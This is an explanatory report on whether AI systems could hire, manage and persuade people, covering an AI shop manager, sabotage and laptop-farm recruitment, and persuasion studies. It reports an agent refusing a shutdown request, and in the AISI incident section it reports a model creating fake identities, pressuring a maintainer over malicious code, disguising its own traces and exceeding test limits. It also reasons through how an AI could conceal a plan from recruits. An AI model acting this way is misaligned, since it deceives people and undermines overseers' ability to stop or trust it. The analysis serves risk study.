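In mid-August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Perrigo's TIME article, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), presented the dismissal as an early glimpse of life with an AI boss. According to Andon Labs' own account, people played a much larger part in the decision than this suggests.

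Luna had written a staff handbook months earlier, but it had disappeared from Luna's memory. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to look for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna at first recommended only a formal warning. It agreed to a dismissal after an Andon Labs employee told it about earlier warnings and prompted it again. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker, which Luna had advised them to do in conversation.

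In a passage quoted by Pirate Wires, Andon Labs wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, suspects that the people in charge led Luna to that decision. That seems a fair reading, since they raised the subject, told Luna to look for its rules and prompted it again after its milder answer.

Reports differ on how strict Luna had been until then. Stan writes that Luna had spent months giving warnings and arranging extra training. LobsterBlog, which draws on TIME's report, says Luna answered "no worries" all 27 times staff arrived late. Both accounts might be true, because an agent that loses track of its own handbook could also forget its warnings.

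Petersson, quoted by Stan, said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. One of the remaining employees told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". After the dismissal, Luna picked a replacement too quickly, recommending someone who had missed the first interview.

### How reliable is an AI manager?

Luna's worst mistakes were failures of memory. An agent that Andon Labs tested on about 25 Fortune journalists had similar trouble. According to Lichtenberg, it was asked for so many things at once that it lost track of orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson said such agents handle one task well but struggle with a hundred at once.

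This is a serious weakness in a system that would have to manage hundreds of people, but it may not last. Anthropic has released stronger models since Sonnet 4.6, and software can store a handbook outside the model's memory and check it before every decision. Petersson also told Inc., as quoted by Barmann, that companies are training newer models to pursue goals more ruthlessly. If he is right, later versions of Luna might be better organised and less forgiving.

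Both cases can make AI managers look more dependable than they are. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that completing a task once shows that it is feasible but is little evidence of how often the system would succeed. Andon Market is one shop, and its owners step in when things go wrong. Nobody has published a count of the RentAHuman errands that agents planned, paid for and got done without help.

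### Leases, bank accounts and orders

In Karnofsky's story, AIs get a human ally to be the legal owner of their headquarters. Andon Market shows that this arrangement can work for an ordinary shop. Luna couldn't own anything, but it could still choose the stock and the staff because a company had put its name on the lease and the account. But the company knew it was working with an AI and wanted the experiment to happen. An AI with a hidden plan would have to deceive the legal owner of its property or find one who didn't object to the plan.

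An agent without a bank account might be able to pay people in cryptocurrency. Of the 303 listings on RentAHuman in February, 13 gave the price in a cryptocurrency. The agent would still depend on the website, which could close its account. To rent a building or employ staff for years, it would probably need a person or a company to answer to landlords, tax offices and courts.

Luna also had little power to enforce its orders. It once approved a worker's request to buy snacks with the company card and then changed its mind, but the worker went anyway. On another day, the same worker was about to leave the shop with nobody in charge, and Luna wrote "STOP". It could watch the door through a camera but couldn't physically keep anyone from leaving. Its only serious threat was dismissal, which required Andon Labs to act.

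The founders can also end the experiment at any time by cancelling the card and closing the shop. In the Fortune test, the agent refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a person. An agent shouldn't let customers switch it off, so the refusal would be more worrying if the request had come from Andon Labs. Neither business is close to causing mass harm or a lasting loss of control.

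### From small errands to harmful projects

People on RentAHuman had little reason to refuse a harmless errand, and selling candles for a company that guarantees your pay is an ordinary job. But a large harmful project would need some people with special skills and many who would work together for months, and any of them might work out what the project was for. People have done harmful jobs for strangers they met online, but neither RentAHuman nor Andon Market shows how many would do so for an AI.

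The low price of errands is less of an advantage than it looks. Suppose a project consists of 20 errands, all of which have to succeed, and each worker has a 60% chance of finishing. With one worker per errand, the project almost always fails:

0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.004%

An agent could hire five people for every errand and need only one of them to finish:

(1 − 0.4⁵)²⁰ ≈ 81%

At RentAHuman's median price of $25, those 100 workers would cost at most $2,500. For a lawful project, hiring extra people wastes a little money. For a harmful one, every extra person is also a possible witness. If each of the 100 had a 2% chance of realising the purpose and telling the police, the chance that at least one did so would be:

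1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the errands looked so innocent that each worker's chance was only 0.1%, the total would fall to about 10%. These figures are invented and assume that workers act independently, but they show that the total depends heavily on whether an AI can disguise the work. Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers see a task's description but not its purpose. That would help an AI hide a plan made of deliveries, photos and phone calls.

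Other parts of a plan would be harder to disguise. The person who puts the pieces together sees more than a courier does, and a project that needed a factory would also need managers, technicians and suppliers who talk to one another. One shop with a few employees provides very little evidence about whether an AI could organise such a project, let alone the tens of millions of workers that Lee thinks an AI population would need.

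Hiring through a public website also creates records. The site has the listings, the payments and the workers' profiles, and the workers may have the agent's messages on their phones. If someone noticed the pattern in time, the site could block the account and the police could question the workers.

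## Sabotage and laptop farms, where people are recruited online by strangers

A worker has little reason to refuse to photograph a glacier for an AI agent on RentAHuman. But some people also accept criminal jobs from strangers, as two campaigns run by humans rather than AI show. In the first, recruiters whom European governments link to Russia have paid people to set fires and vandalise buildings. In the second, North Koreans work remotely for Western companies under false names and pay local residents to look after their laptops. Like an AI without robots, the organisers of both campaigns are far away and need someone local to do the physical work.

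### Sabotage in Europe since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officers. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) cites intelligence officials who think Moscow has since outsourced much of those officers' work. Russia denies the accusations.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) keeps a dataset of these cases with the think tank Globsec. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 attacks and plots up to February 2026, including 31 in Poland, and 172 people who took part. About 95% of them had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Forty-four had criminal records, and 25 were 21 or younger, including 11 under 18. The largest group came from former Soviet countries, and many of them were unemployed or in debt.

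Money was the most important motive. About half of the 172 travelled to another country for the job, and most of these travellers got only a few hundred euros. Committed supporters of Russia often got several thousand, probably because they would carry out bigger attacks. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet that covered the first edition of the study, reports that some recruits received as little as $10.

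It is less clear how many recruits knew whom they were working for. ICCT identified 26 with clear pro-Kremlin views, and all but one of them knew. It says many of the others didn't, but gives no figure.

The dataset also can't show what share of saboteurs the police catch, because it mostly covers people investigators have already identified. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified who was responsible. Some of those cases may have nothing to do with Russia. ACLED (2025), which tracks political violence, labels similar events "suspected Russian activity" but warns that the label does not attribute them to Russia.

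### The London warehouse fire

On the night of 20 March 2024, a fire in Leyton, east London, damaged two warehouses that handled humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. In the sentencing remarks for *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), the judge traces the order to set the fire through a chain of people.

The Wagner Group, a Russian private army that had come under state control, commissioned the fire through anonymous accounts on the messaging app Telegram. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester, took the job and offered it to a contact, Jake Reeves. Reeves recruited Nii Mensah, a friend from college. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother. The jury cleared the driver of knowing involvement. A sixth man, Ashton Evans, heard about the plan while buying drugs from Earl.

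| Person | Part in the plot | Knew about Wagner before the fire? | Money | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | Took the job and passed it on | Yes | Said he received €5,000 | 23 years |
| Reeves | Recruited Mensah | No | Expected £8,000, then heard he would get nothing | 13 years |
| Mensah | Recruited two others and filmed the fire | No | Said Reeves offered £20,000; no evidence of payment | 10 years |
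| Rose | Poured petrol and lit it | No | Never received the promised money | 9 years 10 months |
| Asmena | Found the driver and waited in the car | No | Never received the promised money | 8 years |
| Evans | Knew of the attack and didn't report it | Yes | Hoped to profit | 10 years |

These totals include time on licence (supervised release), and some cover other crimes, such as drug dealing in Earl's and Evans's cases. Earl was the only one of the five men behind the fire who knew its purpose beforehand, and the judge found that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". ICCT lists Earl's group among the committed supporters of Russia, which doesn't fit the court's findings.

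The attack was very cheap for the damage it did. The judge put the total cost at about £1.3 million, and Earl's €5,000 was worth about £4,300:

£1,300,000 ÷ £4,300 ≈ 300

The fire did about £300 of damage for each pound Earl said he received. But Wagner wasn't satisfied. The men had left a large knife behind, and security cameras had recorded two of them setting the fire. Whoever ran the Telegram accounts criticised the clumsy work, apparently refused to pay the full fee, and told Earl to get approval for the time and place of the next fire.

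Earl's next targets were a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair that belonged to a Russian dissident, whom he also planned to kidnap. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the warehouse fire and before he could carry out either plan. They arrested Reeves and Mensah the following week, but Rose and Asmena remained free until August.

### What recruits do when they learn the purpose

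In London, the people who found out what was going on neither refused nor went to the police, the two reactions that keeping recruits ignorant is supposed to prevent. Reeves learned after the fire that Wagner was behind it and went on discussing the Mayfair attacks. He may have been trying to get the money he thought he was owed, but he also approached Mensah again. Mensah, who by then knew the background too, was willing to consider more work. Evans had known all along and told nobody, even after Earl's arrest.

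They had some limits. Earl proposed an explosion in Mayfair, and Evans asked whether a fire would do, because he didn't want anyone hurt. Earl said he didn't either, but kept planning an attack on premises with flats above them. People who will burn a warehouse for money might still refuse to help kill large numbers of people, though this case can't show how many would.

Recruits are also less useful when they know little about the job. The men in Leyton had pictures of the site but didn't know which goods mattered. If someone had moved the aid to another building, they would probably have burned the wrong building. They may also have taken too few precautions because they thought they were committing an ordinary arson. Earl and Evans, who knew more, expected every spy agency to investigate the Mayfair attack.

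Courts may punish recruits for a purpose they didn't know about. The judge ruled that the fire had a terrorist connection for all five men, but gave this less weight for the four who didn't know about it. She compared them to a burglar who agrees to steal a locked case without asking what is inside. The burglar's crime is more serious if the case holds medicine for a dying person than if it holds somebody's lunch. Long sentences might deter people from accepting such jobs, but only if they hear about the sentences before they get an offer.

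### Who gets the harder jobs

Recruits have sometimes failed even at arson. In September 2024, two people tried to attack a Lithuanian company that made military equipment for Ukraine. Another pair travelled from Spain for a second attempt but couldn't set the equipment on fire. According to ICCT, the organisers also sent someone to inspect the damage and used an intermediary in Spain, so the plot involved at least six people.

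More demanding operations tend to involve people with training or closer ties to the organisers. In November 2025, three people blew up a railway line in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the broken section. One of the three had reportedly worked with Russian intelligence before. ICCT also describes 11 Serbians whom police linked to a series of provocations across Europe. A twelfth person had reportedly trained them in Serbia.

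If investigators are right, the organisers of a failed attack on Leipzig/Halle airport in August 2026 also seem not to have trusted recruits to do the job alone. *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (The Insider, 2026) describes a drone with a detonator, found near a Ukrainian transport plane. Investigators suspect a Russian intelligence operative and a Belarusian petty criminal, according to Zoria (2026), *A Russian intelligence operative and a Belarusian petty criminal*. The operative apparently organised the attack, and a torn piece of the Belarusian's glove was found on the gear used to fly the drone.

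### Why North Korean workers need American homes

Thousands of North Koreans do computer work for foreign companies to earn money for their government. Many American companies would never knowingly hire them, so they apply under stolen or borrowed American identities. But a company usually sends a new employee a laptop, and expects it to go to an American address and connect from there.

The scheme therefore needs helpers who live in the United States. According to the FBI (2025), they receive the laptops and provide an American internet connection. Fortune describes them switching on the machines each morning so that workers abroad can log in. A home with many such computers is called a laptop farm.

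Christina Chapman ran the best-known laptop farm from her home in Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 American companies, including an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. Investigators took over 90 laptops from her house, each with a note naming the company and identity it belonged to. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

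Chapman also had to pay $176,850, the amount Fortune (2025) says she had charged the North Koreans. That is about 1% of what the scheme earned. In a second case, the Justice Department says that six helpers received at least $696,000, or about 14% of the more than $5 million the scheme earned from over 100 companies.

The Justice Department announced that case in June 2025, together with searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. Its later statement, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, reports that Kejia Wang, who supervised at least five other helpers, was sentenced to nine years and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months. Eight other defendants are still at large.

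In this case too, the person with the most responsibility, Kejia Wang, had closer ties to the organisers than a stranger recruited online would have. He went to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean.

### How the laptop farms have survived

These prosecutions have not ended the scheme. In September 2026, officers raided more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). Prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies, and allege that the two hosted laptops at various times from 2019 to 2026.

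The three schemes together earned about $25 million over several years. The US Treasury estimates that North Korea's worker schemes earned nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, so these cases cover only a small part of the business. Schemes in other prosecutions or involving other countries account for some of the difference.

The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) says the organisers have also adapted by using more laptop farms with fewer computers in each, so that one raid does less damage. The raids fit this description. Chapman had over 90 laptops in one house, while searches of 21 sites in June 2025 found about 137 in total, or six or seven per site. The Texas raids found fewer than five devices per home.

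According to the FBI, some helpers know what they are part of and others don't. The organisers look for people in financial trouble who will follow instructions without asking questions. They have paid helpers to appear on camera, attend interviews, and do tasks that require a human body, such as giving fingerprints and taking urine tests.

The North Korean organisers have also hired people to intimidate others. Greig quotes the FBI as saying they sent Americans to companies and to the homes of laptop hosts to do this. Luna, the AI manager at Andon Market, could do nothing when a worker ignored its instructions. But the North Korean case shows that a distant organiser can sometimes pay one person to put pressure on another, though this is much easier with a single household than with a city.

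A laptop farm is like a small version of the secret headquarters in Karnofsky's takeover story, because people keep computers running for someone they may never have met. But 90 laptops can fit in an ordinary house and use little power, while a large population of AIs would need thousands of expensive chips, and the host would have trouble explaining how much electricity they used.

### If an AI were the organiser

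Human organisers are limited partly by time. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* describes a dance teacher who recruited at least a dozen saboteurs in four EU countries in 2024. An AI could talk to thousands of people at once, in any language and at any hour, and compare what had gone wrong in hundreds of earlier jobs. Experiments have begun to test how many of those people it could persuade.

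Suppose an AI made 100 times as many attacks possible, and each did as much damage as the London fire:

151 × 100 × £1.3 million ≈ £20 billion

That would be expensive, but it wouldn't be mass harm when spread over four years and a whole continent. The estimate is also high, since many of the 151 cases were foiled plots or vandalism. The harm could be much worse if the attacks came during another emergency, such as a long blackout.

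Fortune reports that the North Korean workers already use AI to invent convincing job applicants. The FBI says they also pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to send out applications, sit through interviews and do the actual jobs. A capable AI could do most of that work itself, but it would still need a person to sign for the laptop and take the urine test.

Poor supervision caused some of the recruits' incompetence, and an AI might supervise them better. Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl, but Earl had little expertise. An AI could give clearer instructions and correct mistakes immediately, as in Cotra's example of workers with earpieces. It could also pay people on time, which would remove one source of quarrels.

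Other limits come from the recruits. Someone who commits a crime for quick money may boast to a friend, as Reeves did, or leave a knife at the scene. An AI could warn against both but couldn't prevent either. It also couldn't meet recruits in person to train them or see how they behaved under pressure. The harder operations in Europe suggest that such contact matters, although an AI might partly make up for the lack of it with months of friendly messages.

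More attacks would also give the police more suspects, phones and payments to examine. Governments that now treat sabotage as a series of separate crimes would probably respond very differently to ten attacks a day. Even a hundredfold increase would involve only about 17,000 recruits, far short of the tens of millions of workers that Lee thinks an AI population would need. Those workers would also have to come back every morning for years, as the laptop hosts did, though the hosts' work was easy.

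The police have had much less success with the organisers. The judge in the London case noted that no Russian had risked discovery or capture. When police arrest a recruit, the organisers can look for another. An AI would have the same advantage if its servers were well hidden or in a country that protected it. But if it were running in an American company's data centre, investigators who traced its messages could ask the company to switch it off.

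## Persuasion experiments and what AI can get people to do

Many of the saboteurs and laptop hosts needed little persuading because they wanted the money that strangers offered them. An AI might also need help from people who wouldn't do it for money. RAND listed the ability to persuade or deceive people among its four requirements for causing extinction.

Persuasion can mean several things, though. Suppose the AI that schedules power-line repairs is trying to keep a crew away from one town. It has to convince the crew that another town needs them more. It then has to get them to act on that belief even when doing so has a downside for them, such as a shouting match with hospital staff. If people in the town start dying, it also has to keep the crew's support.

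Experiments on tens of thousands of people have tested how well AI changes beliefs. Tests of whether AI can persuade people to make sacrifices have mostly involved small sums of money and small favours. Researchers have hardly tested whether AI can win people's loyalty.

### Changing beliefs

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, recruited 76,977 British adults to chat with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to change their view, and rated the statement again. On average, the chat moved them 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage they tested would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. A month after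 talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

Personal details about the participant added less than one point. Salvi and colleagues had found a larger effect in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), a study of short online debates among 900 Americans. When GPT-4 knew basic facts such as its opponent's age and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it did no better than a human. But that study was far smaller, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%, and the team measured opinions only straight after the debate.

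People in these two experiments lost nothing by changing their minds. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with money at stake, using a ten-question quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for steering them towards an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Quiz takers followed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and the paid humans 59.9% of the time. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, compared with 45% when Claude argued for the wrong answer.

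Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each new question, so by the tenth question its lead was:

13 − (9 × 1) = 4 points

The drop came mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Catching a human in the same way made no difference to how often they followed that person's later advice. However, the experiment required Claude to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. An AI with a long-term plan could give honest advice for months and lie only when it mattered.

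Earlier comparisons of AI with human persuaders produced conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. Newer experiments favour AI more clearly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI models with real campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative to them.

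The hardest test of AI persuasion so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), whose human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The gap narrowed but didn't close after 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The researchers found nobody among the 275 human persuaders who reliably beat the AI.

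Most of the change had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An AI that needed people to hold a belief for a year would probably have to keep talking to them.

### Why the more persuasive models were less accurate

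The models in the 2025 study were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to moral values.

But the facts-and-evidence instruction also made the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when it followed that instruction and 78% when it followed others. Extra training that made open models 2.3 points more persuasive also cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

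One possible reason is that falsehoods persuade better than facts, since a liar can invent whatever the argument needs. Another is that a model making many more claims gets more of them wrong. To test the first explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up. It became less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests the errors were a by-product of making so many claims.

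So an AI may not gain much by lying about politics, but people may not notice if it does lie. In the 2026 contests, whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner made (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Few people could check a claim about tax policy during a short chat, whereas a repair crew told that the power is back on can go and look.

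### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion may not lead to any action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI tried to get them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The first experiment measured four actions, and the AI's effect depended a lot on what each action involved.

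| Action | What it cost | Effect of talking to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | A name and email address | 12.8 percentage points more people signed |
| Leave a donation with the campaign instead of switching charity | Nothing | 11.3 points more people did so |
| Give part of a bonus to the campaign | A few pence | 8p more on average, or 4.9% of the bonus |
| Click a screen up to 100 times to raise money | Tedious effort | 2.3 more clicks on average |

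These effects are measured in different units, so the table can't show exactly how quickly persuasion weakens as people are asked to give up more. But the AI was clearly less successful when people had to give up money or effort. The effect on clicking also stopped being statistically significant when the researchers left out one popular petition about child poverty.

In the second experiment, the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. Presenting facts about the issue was the best way to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. Asking people to plan when and how they would act was among the best ways to get them to sign. The AI got signatures mainly from people who already supported the petition, while it changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't.

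AI can do better at getting people to donate money when it uses a suitable approach. In the 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with professional fundraisers whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Participants had also only just received the bonus, which made it easier to part with than savings.

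Most persuasion research on elections has not measured how people voted. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that a chat with an AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar chats moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The researchers measured preferences, so nobody knows how many people changed their vote.

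A few experiments have tested whether people will do something wrong or unpleasant. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib and colleagues paid people according to the number they reported from a private die roll, so they could cheat. Advice that encouraged cheating led people to report higher numbers, and AI-written advice worked as well as human advice even when people knew an AI had written it. Advice to be honest had no clear effect.

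In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier and colleagues tested whether people would obey a robot. Either a human or a small robot, secretly controlled by a researcher, had participants rename computer files for up to 80 minutes and told them to carry on when they tried to stop. Twelve of the 14 people supervised by the human continued to the end, compared with six of the 13 supervised by the robot. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a machine can have some authority over people who would rather stop.

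Köbis and colleagues studied people giving orders to AI, rather than the reverse, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 people, again using die rolls. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could hand the reporting to a machine and set it a general goal, such as making more profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. They didn't have to tell the machine to lie, which seems to have made cheating easier.

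The same researchers compared how people and AI models responded to plain instructions to cheat. Fewer than half of the human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions, even though they could earn money by doing so, while most of the AI models obeyed. This is mildly encouraging about human intermediaries, because many refused a dishonest order over a trivial sum. But it also shows that an organisation that replaces clerks with AI loses some people who would have refused such orders.

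None of these actions is anywhere near as serious as setting fire to a warehouse. An average effect can also mislead, because an AI that wanted a few recruits wouldn't need to persuade the average person. If it contacted a million people and only one in 10,000 agreed to do something harmful, it would have:

1,000,000 × 0.01% = 100 recruits

The finding that AI gets signatures mainly from existing supporters suggests that such an AI should look for people who already share its aim or have a grievance it can use. A mass approach would also leave 999,900 people who were contacted but didn't join, any of whom could report it. To avoid that, the AI would have to hide its purpose until it had found the few people likely to say yes.

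### An AI that pressured a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI tried to manipulate someone who, unlike the participants in these experiments, had not agreed to take part. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

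Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, publicly used software project. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files and messages to other people to get them to run its code.

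The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that the attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 test runs with Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended limits of the test and affected real people or organisations.

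Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked again in simulated versions of the test. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports similar conduct by an OpenAI model, including the use of fake identities.

The maintainer was in a good position to refuse because he or she could read the code, expected to turn down bad contributions, and lost nothing by saying no. An employee who gets an urgent request from what looks like several senior colleagues may have none of those advantages.

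### Loyalty to GPT-4o

OpenAI accidentally set off the best-known display of loyalty to an AI in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested online under the slogan "keep4o", and some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days. Huiqian Lai analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the campaign and found that some users had built their work around GPT-4o and others saw it as a companion they couldn't replace.

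OpenAI hadn't set out to create a following for one model, and there is no sign that GPT-4o organised the campaign. But companies train chatbots partly on what users like, and people like warmth and agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update because it flattered users too much, and the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. This kind of training can make users attached to a chatbot even if that isn't intended by the company or the AI.

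A second campaign failed to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the model's removal in January 2026 and went ahead on 13 February despite petitions and protests. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

By then, several lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, and the campaigners still wanted to keep it. This is some evidence that people can stay attached to a model despite reports of harm. But the campaigners could reasonably think that the model had helped them, and signing a petition or cancelling a subscription takes little effort. This doesn't show that they would guard a data centre or stay loyal to an AI that was openly killing people.

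The quiz experiment suggests the opposite, since people trusted Claude less after catching it arguing for something false. But they had used it for only a few minutes and had no attachment to it. Someone who had confided in an AI for two years might make excuses for it instead. Settling this would take an experiment in which an AI wins people's affection and then does serious harm, which nobody could ethically run.

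People might help an AI without feeling any affection for it. The survivors in Yudkowsky and Soares's story help Sable because they need medicine, and two of the London recruits kept discussing new attacks after they learned that Wagner was behind the fire. Need and money may keep people helping longer than a good argument, whose effect seems to fade within months.

### The dispute over superpersuasion

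Some people expect AI to become far more persuasive than any human, an ability they call superpersuasion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. An AI with an extreme form of this ability could talk a guard into opening a door or a general into starting a war, so a lack of robots would hardly limit it.

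The argument starts from the point that human ability isn't a natural limit on persuasion. The best human persuaders learn from a few thousand conversations, while an AI can learn from millions and try out different replies before it sends one. Hackenburg and colleagues showed a simple version of this in 2025, using about 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small open model became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. They also suggested that AI might overtake elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly, and the 2026 contests with debaters confirmed this.

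Sceptics can point out that AI won those contests by writing more, and faster. It averaged 294 words per message and wrote them almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. On a phone call, saying 294 words would take about two minutes at 150 words a minute, and a human can talk just as fast, so AI may have a much smaller advantage in speech than in text. Even so, an AI that could match a champion debater on any subject, in thousands of calls at once, would be very useful to whoever controlled it.

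Another reply is that people are hard to persuade when something is at stake. Most quiz takers rejected Claude's wrong answers. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns, and their best estimate was that adverts and visits by campaigners had no effect on how people voted in general elections. Psychologists have also proposed hard limits to how far anyone can change another person's mind. But these results mostly concern strangers and brief contact, so they are weaker evidence about an adviser whom an official has trusted for a year.

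Rival messages can also cancel each other out. If both sides in an election use the same AI, neither gains much. Officials could also have the kind of loyal personal AI Buterin describes check what other systems tell them. This argument assumes the rival AIs are independent. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when everyone uses the same few systems, power goes to whoever decides what those systems argue for. If the systems were misaligned and had similar goals, they could argue well for one side and badly for the other.

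Finally, the gains may be levelling off. In the 2025 study, ten times as much computing power for training went with 1.59 points more persuasion. If that continued, adding ten points by this means alone would take:

10^(10 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 2 million times as much computing power

Better training can make AI more persuasive without making the model larger, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. But the newer experiments don't show a large increase in persuasiveness. In 2025 the researchers estimated that the most persuasive AI they could build would move people 15.9 points, and the AI in the main 2026 contests moved them about 14. This comparison is only rough because the issues and comparison groups were different.

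Current evidence suggests that AI is somewhat better than the best humans at changing strangers' opinions by text, but not that it can make most people do whatever it wants. This limit would be a problem for an AI that had to talk a guard into a crime in one conversation. It might matter less for an AI that advised officials every day, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, though the story also makes Agent-5 superhumanly good at politics.

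### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe. Its first Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous AI abilities, listed persuasion in December 2023 alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and AI that acts autonomously. A model at the highest risk level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. No OpenAI model came close to that level, though in one test the company's models wrote arguments about as persuasive as those of the top 10% to 20% of writers on a debate forum, which OpenAI rated a medium risk.

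In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list. It said it would instead address the risk through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of people who misused them. The new framework concentrates on abilities that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To qualify, the harm must also be immediate or irreversible.

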